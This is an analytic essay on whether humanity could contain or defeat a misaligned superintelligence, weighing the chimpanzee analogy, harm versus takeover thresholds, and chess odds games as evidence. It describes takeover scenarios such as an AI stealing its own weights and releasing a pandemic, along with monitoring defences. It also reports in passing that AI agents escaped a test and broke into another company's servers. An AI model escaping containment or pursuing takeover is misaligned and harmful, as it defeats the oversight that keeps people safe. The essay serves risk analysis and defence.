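# Could a Dangerous Superintelligence Still Be Controlled or Defeated?

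## What the question asks, and what would count as defeat

A superintelligence is an artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). No system built so far fits this definition, but some AI companies are trying to build one. Researchers disagree about what people could still do if such a system turned against them. Some think the difference in ability would decide the outcome before any struggle began. Others think people might still be able to contain or deter an AI capable of terrible damage, or recover from the damage it did.

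The AI in question is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals that conflict with what people want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the science, uses the word similarly, for systems whose goals "conflict with the intentions of developers, users, or society more broadly" (quoted by ASIS International). A misaligned system's goals may be only slightly off and do little harm, but the question here assumes that a misaligned AI exists and acts against people. Whether anyone will build one is a separate question. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) distinguishes how hard it is to give an AI the intended goals from whether, if that fails, the AI would actually succeed in overthrowing humanity. Someone can be very worried about the first problem and still doubt that the AI would succeed.

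### The two positions in short

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote the book that Kraus reviews, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They think humanity would have no chance against a superintelligence, and compare the contest to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. Others compare it to chimpanzees at war with a nuclear-armed civilisation. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the switches in a computer chip flip far faster than neurons fire, so a machine could in principle think thousands of times faster than a person. It could also copy itself in minutes. Most importantly, it could use science that nobody has yet worked out, and people cannot prepare a defence against a weapon they cannot conceive of. On this view, knowing the AI's weaknesses would help little, because the AI would choose an attack in which they did not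 matter.

Kraus replies that intelligence is not the same as power. Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story in which an AI named Sable steals a copy of its own program, reaches biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. Kraus argues that people could have made each step harder, with better security at the company and the laboratories, and with cheaper AI models that read the suspect AI's messages for signs of a plot. Developing new weapons also requires experiments, which take time. The AI would face billions of people and possibly billions of other capable AI agents, some of which might side with humans. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people would not know how to keep those agents loyal. At its strongest, Kraus's reply is that a takeover requires many successes against resistance, and intelligence does not guarantee each of them.

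The two camps differ over the power gap, which is the difference between what the AI and humanity can each achieve when the other resists. Superior skill widens the gap, but numbers, technology and resources also affect it.

Some evidence suggests that the disagreement is more about mechanisms than values. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the arguments about AI that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast, and compared optimistic with pessimistic arguments about existential risk. Claims about causes made up 40.1 per cent of the underlying points of conflict, forecasts 25.7 per cent, and value judgements 11.1 per cent. One comparison is between the computer scientist Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, who holds that permanent control of a superintelligence is impossible. Both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree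 about how gradually capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure, and evidence could shift disagreements of this kind. The percentages deserve some caution, because podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts and the method captures only what speakers expressed.

### From local damage to extinction

"Defeat" must be defined before anyone can estimate how likely it is. The possible outcomes of a hostile AI's actions are roughly as follows, from least to most severe.

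| Outcome | What happens | Do people keep control of the future? |
|---|---|---|
| Local damage | The AI wrecks computer systems, steals, or injures people in limited places | Yes |
| Mass casualties | Deaths reach the scale of a major war or pandemic | Yes, at great cost |
| Collapse of states | Governments over large areas stop functioning | Only if people can rebuild |
| Takeover with survivors | People live on, but no longer decide what happens | No |
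| Extinction | Nobody survives | No |

Takeover means the lasting loss of human control over the future, whether or not people survive. Humanity has lost for good in the last two rows but not in the first two. The collapse of states could fall on either side, depending on whether civilisation can recover. Bales (2025) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord counts both an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and a permanent, dystopian dictatorship as existential catastrophes, and neither requires that everyone die. A collapse from which people rebuilt in a century would be horrific, but it would not be a permanent defeat.

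*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, is the closest thing to an empirical map of these outcomes. It reviews 130 works and finds 40 scenarios in which people lose control of an AI. Only 12 gave enough detail to estimate the damage, and four of those ended in extinction. The paper sorts outcomes by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), and names three grades. "Deviation" is fairly easy for people to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty. "Strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent.

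The two axes are useful, but the graph Stix and colleagues drew from them is less so. They used the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, so the graph cannot show a disaster that kills very many people and then ends. They also excluded human disempowerment from their scope, and with it most of what the fourth row of the table describes. The present dispute depends on both kinds of case.

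Official documents often use "loss of control" for events far less serious than a takeover. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted by Stix and colleagues, refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". That definition would cover a coding assistant that erased a company's database against instructions, even though regaining control of it was simple. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes cases where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible", and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its emergency response scheme on the difference between those two conditions. People can still regain control in the first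 case, but in the second the outcome is permanent, though not necessarily extinction, according to the same paper.

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control in this sense is a matter of degree, and they argue that people can lose some of it to AI far below superintelligence. The AI need not gain any control itself, since disruption alone can be enough. An extreme example would be an unrecoverable collapse that left no machine in charge.

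The table ranks outcomes by how bad they are for people, which might not match how difficult they are for an AI to achieve. Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for the strongest position an AI could reach, a lead large enough to dominate the world despite all opposition. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* observes that domination may be much harder than destruction, because a ruler may also have to withstand later attacks. For example, an AI that killed everyone with a pathogen and then stopped running when the power stations failed would have defeated humanity without ever dominating the world.

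### Dangerous and unbeatable

An AI is "dangerous" if it is above the harm threshold, meaning that it could cause mass casualties or comparable damage. It is "unbeatable" if it is above the takeover threshold, meaning that it could permanently overpower humanity, either by ruling people or by wiping them out. Many arguments confuse the two. Alarmed writers show that an AI could kill millions and infer that it could not be stopped, while sceptics show that it could be stopped and infer that there is little to fear. Both inferences are invalid because an AI could be above the harm threshold but below the takeover threshold.

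Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, drew nearly the same line. He added to Bostrom's decisive advantage a "major strategic advantage", enough to pose a catastrophic risk to society, and set the threshold for a catastrophe at ten million deaths. He argued that an AI could reach that level through a few "crucial capabilities", such as biological warfare, cyberwarfare or the manipulation of people, without being superhuman at everything. Human-level intelligence may be enough for an AI in the wrong position, since whoever controls a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war.

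The harm threshold is therefore probably well below superintelligence. The takeover threshold is much less clear, and a definition cannot settle it. Bostrom defines superintelligence by its performance, which leaves open whether such a system could defeat eight billion people. Anyone who uses "superintelligence" to mean "an AI that can beat humanity" is assuming the conclusion.

The live dispute is over the range between the thresholds: whether it exists, how wide it is, and how long an AI would stay in it. A little notation helps. Let *H* be the harm threshold and *T* the takeover threshold, on one scale of capability, and let a hostile AI's capability grow at a steady rate *r*. The time it spends in the range is then

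(*T* − *H*) / *r*.

Suppose the range equals four years of progress at the present pace. If AI systems took over AI research and progress ran eight times faster, crossing it would take six months. So a wide range that an AI crosses quickly can give its opponents less time than a narrow one that it crosses slowly. People who agree about *T* and *H* may still disagree about practical questions because they disagree about *r*.

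Kraus reads Yudkowsky and Soares as expecting a clean break between systems weak enough to study safely and the first system that marks a point of no return. Any range in between would be too narrow, or crossed too fast, to be of much use. Kraus sees no good reason to be sure of this break.

The thresholds also change. Sotala points out that how skilled an attacker must be at biological warfare depends on the world's biological defences. The same is true of takeover, since an advantage big enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Better defences raise both thresholds, while giving an AI control of a large company or an army lowers them. A catastrophe that stops short of takeover may also lower them if it leaves institutions too weakened to deal with the next dangerous system.

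Inside the range, people have two kinds of defence. Containment limits an AI's access to the world so that it cannot cause the harm. Mitigation reduces, stops or repairs harm that an AI has begun to cause. Mitigation has two parts, which Stix and colleagues separate in their account of persistence. People have to prevent the AI from doing more, and they also have to interrupt whatever it has already started, because switching off a machine that released a virus does not stop the virus.

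In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found early signs of the relevant capabilities in current systems, but not at levels that would enable loss of control in the report's demanding sense. That summer, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into another company's servers. The August edition of the *Singapore Consensus* still described the findings as evidence about component capabilities, not as proof that current systems can cause a full loss of control.

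### Superhuman with weaknesses

An AI could greatly outperform people and still have exploitable weaknesses, which are flaws or dependences that a less capable opponent can find and use. Bostrom's phrase "virtually all domains" leaves some room for one, but the better argument comes from the systems people already use, whose abilities are strikingly uneven. Researchers call this "jagged" intelligence. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes it as pockets of high competence among holes of high error. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) summarizes evidence that leading systems excel in difficult fields but still fail at some forms of counting, at spatial reasoning and at recovering from errors in long tasks.

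*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026), a March paper on what tests of AI miss, describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, kept failing a task about chess endgames. The paper calls the agent's coding ability superhuman. The agent had feedback on its failures, and it had already loaded chess software that it could have used to check whether its proposed positions were valid. It had the skill to fix the problem, but it continued with the same bad strategy.

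A newer model may well have fixed that particular flaw. The paper attributes it to the agent's lack of metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking, which lets a competent adult notice a weakness and work around it. If that ability develops along with the others, a superintelligence might repair most of its flaws before an opponent could use them. If it develops later, large flaws could persist in a system that is otherwise far ahead. Nobody knows which to expect, so it is unclear how much comfort people should take from the flaw.

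The holes are also hard to find. The paper stresses that human intuition is bad at predicting how such systems fail, and defenders can't exploit a weakness they haven't located. Unevenness also helps the attacker in one respect, because an AI that is hopeless at chess endgames may still be excellent at designing pathogens. Sotala answers the objection that intelligence has many dimensions by saying that an AI needs to be superhuman only in the ones that matter.

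### What an assessor has to settle

Reaching a conclusion under these definitions requires answering several questions. Does the comparison with chimpanzees fit the position people would be in? How have weaker sides beaten more skilled ones in games and wars, and could people beat a superintelligence the same way? What would an AI have to do to overpower humanity? If it had killed millions of people, how much more would it have to do to cause human extinction or take over? Would some AI try and fail before another succeeded, and so provide a warning shot (a harmful but survivable event that could prompt people to act)? What could isolation and emergency countermeasures achieve once an attack was under way? If the AI had become too strong to punish, would it still have any reason to spare people? Given the answers, how long would a hostile AI be both dangerous and beatable?

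## Testing the comparison with chimpanzees

Chimpanzees are physically stronger than people and probably have better short-term memory, yet their survival now depends on what people choose to do. Many writers on AI treat this as a preview of humanity's position next to a superintelligence. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People dominate chimpanzees, and they do so because they are more intelligent.
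2. A superintelligence would stand to people as people stand to chimpanzees.
3. People have many frailties, and these do not save the chimpanzees.
4. Therefore an AI's weaknesses would not save people.

If the conclusion is right, a superintelligence would win despite its flaws, so the uneven abilities of AI systems offer little comfort. But the argument relies on an analogy, so it works only if the two cases are alike in whatever decides who wins.

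### Versions of the argument

A well-known version of the comparison is the "gorilla problem" of Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In a passage from his book *Human Compatible*, quoted in *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024), Russell writes that the gorilla's ancestors accidentally gave rise to the human lineage and that gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow".

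Russell uses chimpanzees to make a narrower point in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019). Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, had argued that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell replies that chimpanzees are probably better than people at recalling sequences of digits. By Kelly's reasoning, people are therefore not smarter than chimpanzees, but this does not help the chimpanzees.

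Yudkowsky's version comes from an argument with François Chollet, who created the Keras programming library. Chollet had written that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design ever better AI systems, is impossible. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky repeatedly answers that Chollet's premises are also true of chimpanzees. Chollet, for example, says that a person's brain is only one part of a system that includes the body, the environment, other people and culture. Yudkowsky agrees, but adds that this did not stop humans from becoming much smarter than chimpanzees. To illustrate a large gap, he gives the example of somebody in 1517, who would not recognise the design of an air conditioner as a way to cool a house because nobody yet knew how temperature relates to pressure. Yudkowsky thinks the gap between humans and chimpanzees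 is similar in kind but much larger.

AISafety.info, a website that introduces newcomers to AI risk, argues that people would win a war against all the world's chimpanzees, and would still win if the numbers were equal. When BBC Science Focus asked Paul Scharre, who studies AI and warfare at the Center for a New American Security, about a war with AI, he laughed and asked whether chimpanzees could win a war against humans. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) compares expecting people to control a hostile superintelligence to expecting gorillas to control humans, or small children to control an adult. It concludes that people could stop such a system only before it became superintelligent.

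The AISafety.info version depends on a broad definition of intelligence that covers any trait that contributes to effective decisions. Teamwork, planning and a talent for learning from others all count, so it is easy to accept that people dominate chimpanzees through intelligence. But the same definition makes it harder to show that an AI would have a similar advantage over people, because the AI would have to be far ahead in everything that makes decisions effective. Excelling at science and programming would not be enough.

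None of these writers gives one side nuclear weapons when comparing people with chimpanzees, though Yudkowsky comes close when he tells Chollet that people have nuclear weapons and octopuses don't. The war between chimpanzees and a nuclear-armed civilisation is therefore best read as a strengthened form of the argument, which makes the outcome look more certain by adding a gap in weapons to the gap in intelligence. However, people developed nuclear weapons only after a long rise in power. Giving the AI their equivalent at the start of the war assumes that it has already made a similar rise.

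### Frailties that chimpanzees cannot use

The premise about frailties is the easiest to accept. People dominate chimpanzees even though people need sleep, food and clean water, and chimpanzees outdo them on some mental tasks. A commenter on the forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* adds, citing the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*, that chimpanzees react faster in some complex tasks and do better in games where a player must be unpredictable.

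Human frailties don't help chimpanzees, because chimpanzees cannot work out that cities depend on power stations and could not tell other chimpanzees if they did. People, however, can investigate an AI. Another commenter on the same post points out that researchers can already learn something from a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts to shape its behaviour. They can also use prompts to test how it would act in a given situation, more precisely than anyone could test a human mind.

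The chimpanzees' failure mostly shows that weaknesses are useless to an opponent who cannot study them. It supports the conclusion about AI only if people would understand a superintelligence as poorly as chimpanzees understand people, which is part of what the second premise assumes. Yudkowsky's air conditioner example gives that assumption some support, because people in 1517 had brains like ours and would still have missed the point of the design. But they could have smashed the machine without knowing how it worked. People who don't understand an opponent's plan are at a serious disadvantage, but they can sometimes still wreck something the plan depends on.

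### Intelligence or accumulated culture

The premise that people dominate chimpanzees through intelligence has drawn the most criticism. A commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* quotes David Chapman's objection, from his book *Better without AI*, that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. Technologies that greatly increased human power began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago. Chapman attributes them to cultural evolution and thinks a rise in innate intelligence almost certainly did not cause the industrial revolution.

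Henrich's examples, as the commenters report them, support the idea that individual cleverness achieves little by itself. European explorers died in places where hunter-gatherers lived, because they had not learned the local skills. Some isolated societies lost the ability to make complex technology such as boats when their populations became too small. But one commenter doubts that early humans were as close to chimpanzees as Chapman implies. Anatomically modern humans already depended on cooking and grinding their food, and each generation had to learn these skills from the last, so the capacity for culture may be much older than the power it eventually gave.

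Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar objection in their 2025 essay on AI as "normal technology" for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They separate an AI's capability from its power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern people differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate, which Narayanan and Kapoor attribute to technology and knowledge. On their account, an AI's growing capability becomes dangerous only if it turns into power, and people can intervene at that step.

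Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will be more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people who have AI to help them. They expect human limits to matter less in most real-world tasks than in chess. For example, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion is hard to test. They discount an experiment in which people gave up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate voluntarily. By that standard, an AI that excelled at raising money for charity would not refute them.

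This reply does not fully address the case of a hostile superintelligence. People with AI help can match an AI only if their helpers are nearly as capable as the opponent and remain loyal. If the hostile system is the most capable one, people must rely on weaker helpers. Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim to cover this case. They consider superintelligence, as usually conceived, incoherent, and they exclude military AI from their analysis.

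Yudkowsky answers the argument from culture in his reply to Chollet, who had written that children raised in the wild never develop human intelligence. Yudkowsky says that human children have always grown up among other humans, so natural selection did not favor brains that could develop without them. The failure of wild children to develop human intelligence therefore doesn't show how much of it is stored in our surroundings. He points to AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself the board game Go in three days without studying human games and surpassed the players who had inherited centuries of knowledge about it.

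The example shows that a machine can sometimes do without human culture. But a program can play millions of games of Go quickly and with little risk, and few important activities are like that. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast Go with self-driving cars, which also improved through repeated practice but took over two decades because mistakes on the road are dangerous.

I think the two explanations are less opposed than they seem to be.

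Nobody could have given human culture to chimpanzees, because they cannot absorb it. Human power required both a certain kind of mind and thousands of years of accumulated knowledge.

If so, the comparison with AI is less direct, because chimpanzees almost entirely lack what made people powerful, whereas people and an AI would both have it. *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (Vinding, 2020) describes the difference in understanding and technology between chimpanzees and modern humans as a step from zero to one, which cannot happen twice. An AI could not be the first to accumulate knowledge, though it might accumulate it faster than people do or hold more of it.

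Speed alone might still be enough. One commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* imagines being awake for only one day a month while everyone else lives normally. After a few such days, the sleeper would be overwhelmed by the changes. The commenter adds that the analogy is fair only if the world is already full of fast AI systems.

### One divide or a steady rise

That post also asks whether more intelligent animals generally dominate less intelligent ones. Chimpanzees live alongside lions and leopards, which kill them fairly often. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) similarly observes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice.

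Two simple rules fit the human case. Let *a* be the intelligence of the more intelligent side and *b* that of the other. On a gap rule, the more intelligent side dominates whenever

*a* − *b* > *d*,

where *d* is some fixed amount. On a divide rule, it dominates only when the two sides fall on either side of a critical level *θ*:

*a* ≥ *θ* > *b*.

People dominate chimpanzees under both rules. The divide rule explains why chimpanzees do not dominate leopards or mice, since all three are below *θ*. The gap rule also explains this, but only if *d* is larger than the distance between a chimpanzee and a mouse.

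The rules lead to different predictions for AI. Under the gap rule, a sufficiently intelligent AI would dominate people. Under the divide rule, people are already above *θ*, so the AI would need to cross a second divide that people have not crossed. Participants in the discussion suggest some candidates, such as being able to copy oneself or being an expert in every field at once. Nobody has shown that any of these would have the same effect as the first divide. The post's author considers the question open and has seen no reason to be, say, 90 per cent confident that a second divide exists.

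In a written dialogue from late 2021, AI researcher Richard Ngo and Yudkowsky disagree about this comparison. Ngo had once found it fairly compelling that AI would advance rapidly because humans had done so by evolutionary standards, but he became less convinced when he looked at the details. He argues that a sharp cultural shift caused part of the rapid human advance, and that AI training will not include one. He also argues that early humans would have developed more gradually if they had been able to learn culture from another intelligent species. AI systems do have people around them, who fill in whatever the systems cannot yet do.

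Yudkowsky replies that AI will have other advantages that humans lacked. Brains cannot be joined together or enlarged at will, but a developer may be able to run more and more of an AI. He also expects the history of AI to have odd thresholds of its own, because complicated histories usually do. Ngo answered at the time that it was hard to make a neural network more capable by giving it more computation while it ran, but this is now outdated. By 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor were describing this technique, called "inference-time scaling", as a new paradigm in the field.

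Yudkowsky's general point is reasonable and gives us reason to expect surprises, but we can't infer from it how large they will be. Ngo's point is mainly about how suddenly AI will gain power. Even if he is right and the rise is gradual, AI could still end up far ahead, though people would have more time to notice and respond.

### Who holds the weapons at the start

In the war with the chimpanzees, people already have their civilisation when the conflict begins. But at the start of a conflict with a new superintelligence, people would hold the nuclear weapons, run the power stations and own the computers on which the AI depended. The comparison may then be reversed, with people as the nuclear-armed civilisation and the AI as a very clever newcomer.

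*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) gives the most developed form of this objection. John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, separates a "central system", which does the thinking, from the "peripheral systems" through which it affects the world. Weapons, laboratories and even words are peripheral systems. Joseph Stalin was not superintelligent, but with the Soviet security apparatus he could kill one million people in 1937 and 1938. Sotos remarks that Stalin could not have done so with the same brain in Switzerland. A new superintelligence would have only the peripheral systems that people had already built and that it could reach.

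An AI would need time to build anything new its plan required, such as seven billion doses of a vaccine-resistant smallpox. Sotos calls this delay a "vulnerability window", in which people could still stop the plan. A commenter on *that alien message the animation*, a forum post about a story in which humans outthink their slower creators, makes a related point about computing power. The commenter argues that an AI has only the computers people give it until it has taken over part of the world, and that this partial takeover is a large part of the difficulty.

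Carlsmith also mentions that people decide how to train an AI and whether to release it, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution of humans. This advantage helps only if people use it well, and a misaligned AI is by assumption one that they failed to steer.

Defenders of the chimpanzee comparison reply that starting positions can change. The fable *oh think of the bananas* describes a man whom chimpanzees hold captive. He persuades them to let him out by behaving well and inventing banana farming. Eventually he escapes, and his descendants cover the earth and build nuclear weapons. The chimpanzees had every advantage at first, but gave it up because the man was useful to them.

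The fable understates the danger in some ways. The man had to invent everything himself, while an AI inherits much of human knowledge through training. It might not need to invent weapons either, if it could take over human arsenals by breaking into computers or manipulating the people in charge. Unlike chimpanzees, people also depend on systems that supply food, water and energy, and Sotos warns that these are connected to the internet without the elaborate safeguards that protect nuclear weapons. But the fable also overstates the danger, because its chimpanzees understand nothing except bananas. People would recognise at least some of the steps towards an arsenal and could watch for them.

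Sotos also tries to calculate how much a superintelligence would add to existing dangers. Suppose that *N* people are each able to end civilisation, and that each has a probability *P* of doing so in any year. The median time until civilisation ends is then

ln 0.5 / (*N* ln(1 − *P*)).

With 3,000 molecular biologists and a probability of one in a million, the time is 231 years. Adding a superintelligence with the same probability to the group would shorten it by only 28 days.

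The result depends almost entirely on that last assumption. Sotos also considers a murderous superintelligence with a 5 per cent chance of ending civilisation each year, which he equates to adding 50,000 people who each have the one-in-a-million probability. This doesn't trouble him, because he expects there to be that many dangerous people before there is a murderous machine. But if we add 50,000 to the original 3,000, the formula gives about 13 years instead of 231. How much a superintelligence matters therefore depends on how much more its intelligence lets it do with the same weapons and laboratories. The chimpanzee comparison was supposed to show how much more, but we have to assume an answer before we can use the formula.

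### What snakebite shows

Sotos uses snakes to argue that intellect is not everything. Snakes have tiny brains, but they bite about 5 million people a year and kill 100,000 of them.

The figures do show that a much less intelligent creature can harm a more intelligent one. A snake can harm a person without understanding medicine or outwitting them, because its venom acts on a weakness of the human body. Similarly, people might damage a superintelligence by cutting its power or destroying its computers, even if it could outthink them.

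But harming an opponent is different from winning. Snakes kill 100,000 people a year and have not gained any control over humanity. This is the difference between the harm threshold and the takeover threshold, except that here the weaker side does the harm. People could defeat a superintelligence without ruling it, but they would have to stop it, and how much damage that required would depend on how the AI was organised. If it ran in one data centre, a single strike might be enough. If it had thousands of copies in different countries, destroying one would do little to stop the rest, much as killing one person with a snakebite does little to stop humanity.

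### Analogy as proof, disanalogy as refutation

The obvious answer to Scharre's question about chimpanzees winning a war applies to AI only if the two wars are alike, yet people who fear AI often treat the comparison as a proof. The gorilla comparison in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* has the same problem. Gorillas' inability to control humans is evidence about superintelligence only if people would be as helpless as gorillas, which is the point in dispute.

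Yudkowsky is more careful when he uses chimpanzees to argue against Chollet. He says that he is not trying to make the whole case for an intelligence explosion, and that a bad argument for a true conclusion is still a bad argument. Chollet had made general claims about what intelligence cannot do, and one counterexample, such as humans and chimpanzees, is enough to refute a general claim. A single example is much weaker evidence for a forecast, especially when other pairs of animals do not fit the pattern.

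Sceptics make the opposite mistake when they conclude from a difference between the cases that people would be safe. Vinding may be right that the step from chimpanzees to humans cannot happen again. That would remove one reason to expect defeat, but it would not show that people would win. The Spaniards conquered the Aztecs even though both had language, cities and many generations of accumulated knowledge.

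## When a more skilled side loses, in games and in war

Each side's skill is rarely measured before a war, but chess has millions of games between players whose skill was already rated. This is one reason people who write about AI often turn to chess. A beginner cannot predict a grandmaster's next move, since anyone who could predict all the grandmaster's moves would play equally well. But the beginner can predict that the grandmaster will win. By the same reasoning, people need not know how a superintelligence would defeat them to expect that it would. The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, attributes a version of this argument to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles saw no point in discussing the details of the fight, because "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent".

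### What a rating gap predicts

Chess players measure skill with Elo ratings. Let *d* be a player's rating minus the opponent's. The player's expected score, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as ½, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

A player 400 points behind has a *d* of −400 and an expected score of 1/(1 + 10), or about 0.09. At 800 points behind, the expected score is 1/(1 + 100), or about 0.01. Each further 400 points divides the weaker player's expected score by roughly ten.

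*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* gives the chess program Stockfish a rating of 3,700, against a human record of 2,882. At those ratings, the best human player in history could expect to score less than one point in a hundred games against it. The rating formula gives titotal, an amateur rated about 1,100, a one in 1.3 million chance of beating an older version of Stockfish. titotal suspects that the real chance is even lower, about the chance of stumbling on a bug in the program.

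The formula uses only the two players' ratings. It assumes that both players start with the same pieces, and that a player who is better in general is better against everyone. When either assumption fails, a less skilled player may do far better than the formula predicts.

### Starting with extra pieces

Chess players of unequal strength sometimes even up a game by removing pieces from the stronger side, which they call giving odds. titotal tried this against the chess engine Stockfish. When Stockfish played without a queen, titotal lost only one game in ten. Without two bishops, Stockfish won about half the games. Without a rook, it won about 20 games in a row before titotal drew one, and titotal needed some 30 more to win. Without a knight, Stockfish won every game.

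titotal's method was to play safely and exchange pieces at every opportunity. By the usual count of piece values, the player facing a missing queen starts with 39 points against 30, which is 30 per cent more. If both sides then lose all their bishops and knights, the count is 27 against 18, or 50 per cent more, and Stockfish has fewer pieces left with which to set traps. An extra rook helped much less than its value suggests, because a rook starts in the corner and usually joins the fight late. By that time Stockfish had won back most of the difference. An army that needs weeks to mobilise has the same problem.

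It also takes some skill to use an advantage. titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who estimates that an extra knight makes up for about 1,000 rating points when the weaker player is an international master, the rank below grandmaster. For a player rated 1,800 it makes up for perhaps 600, and for an average eight-year-old about 50, since the child will soon lose a piece anyway. (Chimpanzees would gain even less from owning missiles.)

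Stockfish is a poor test of what a skilled player can do with fewer pieces, though, because it was built for ordinary chess and assumes that the opponent will find the best reply. The developers of another program, Leela Chess Zero, have since trained versions to play humans with pieces missing. Most of the results below come from the people who run these bots, although the games were mostly played in public on the website Lichess. *Fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (Leela Chess Zero, 2024) and *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) describe the knight matches, while *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) cover larger handicaps. Kaufman, who tunes the bots, posted other scores on a chess forum, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) and in a discussion with Uri Blass,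 *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025).

| Human player | Leela plays without | Minutes per game + seconds per move | Human's points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Navara, March 2024 | Knight | Mostly 3 + 2 | 7 of 10 | Leela Chess Zero |
| Aleksandr Lenderman, 2024 | Knight | 15 + 10 | 3 of 18 | Leela Chess Zero |
| Awonder Liang, December 2024 | Knight | Mostly 3 + 2 | 4.5 of 14 | Leela Chess Zero |
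| Fabiano Caruana, January 2025 | Knight | 3 + 2 | 0.5 of 9 | Blass |
| Joel Benjamin, January 2025 | Knight | 60 + 30 | 4.5 of 8 | Blass |
| Hikaru Nakamura, 2025 | Rook | 3 + 2 | 4.5 of 14 | Kaufman |
| 17 players, November 2025 | Rook | 90 + 30 | 9 of 31 | Leela Chess Zero |
| Jeffery Xiong, 2026 | Queen (the human gives up a knight) | 3 + 1 | 20 of 34 | Leela Chess Zero |

Navara and Liang had almost identical ratings. Navara won comfortably against Leela when it used a standard neural network. Nine months later, Liang lost heavily to Leela with a network trained for odds games. The handicap was the same, but the program had become much better at playing with it.

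In the same discussion of the Benjamin match, Kaufman (2025) explains that if Leela searches too far ahead from a losing position, it rates every move as losing and picks the one that would hold out longest against a perfect opponent. With a shallower search, it will try moves that a human is likely to answer wrongly. The developers therefore limited it to 20,000 positions per move when it played without a knight, and to 800 when it played without a queen. They found such settings by playing Leela against programs trained to imitate human grandmasters.

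Thinking time also mattered a great deal. Caruana, then second in the world rankings, scored half a point in nine fast games. Benjamin, rated only 2,473, narrowly won his match when he had an hour for each game and Leela moved in a second or two. Comparing rook-odds games at the two speeds, the Leela Chess Zero project estimates that strong humans play about 600 rating points better in slow games. If a conflict with an AI unfolded over years, people could deliberate before each move, but an AI that thought much faster would have a strong incentive to hurry them.

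Even slow games required great precision. In the Jerusalem tournament, every player who beat Leela when it started without a rook scored at least 97 per cent on Lichess's measure of accuracy, and some players lost with scores above 90. In the queen-for-knight games, players needed more than 70 moves on average to defeat Leela. Kraus's point that a takeover requires many successes therefore applies to the defenders as well, since a large lead is of little use to people who make a serious mistake every few dozen decisions.

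Leela's developers estimate that in a slow match it would be even with a grandmaster rated about 2,600 if it played without a knight, and with a master rated about 2,400 if it played without a rook. With equal pieces, a 2,600-rated player has an expected score of 0.002 against a program rated 3,700. An extra knight raises that to about 0.5, so a knight makes up for a rating gap of around 1,100 points. By the same method, a rook makes up for around 1,300. These figures are rough, because 3,700 is Stockfish's rating, not Leela's, and programs are rated mostly on games against other programs.

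They also keep changing. In February 2024, Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* predicted that the rook-odds bot would play at 2,300 to 2,500 in rapid games. Less than two years later, the developers claimed about the same level for games that gave humans much more time.

### How far the chess result carries over

titotal concludes that at some point an advantage in resources is too large for any intelligence to overcome. If the grandmaster argument were sound as it stands, it would also prove that Stockfish must beat an amateur without its queen, and it didn't.

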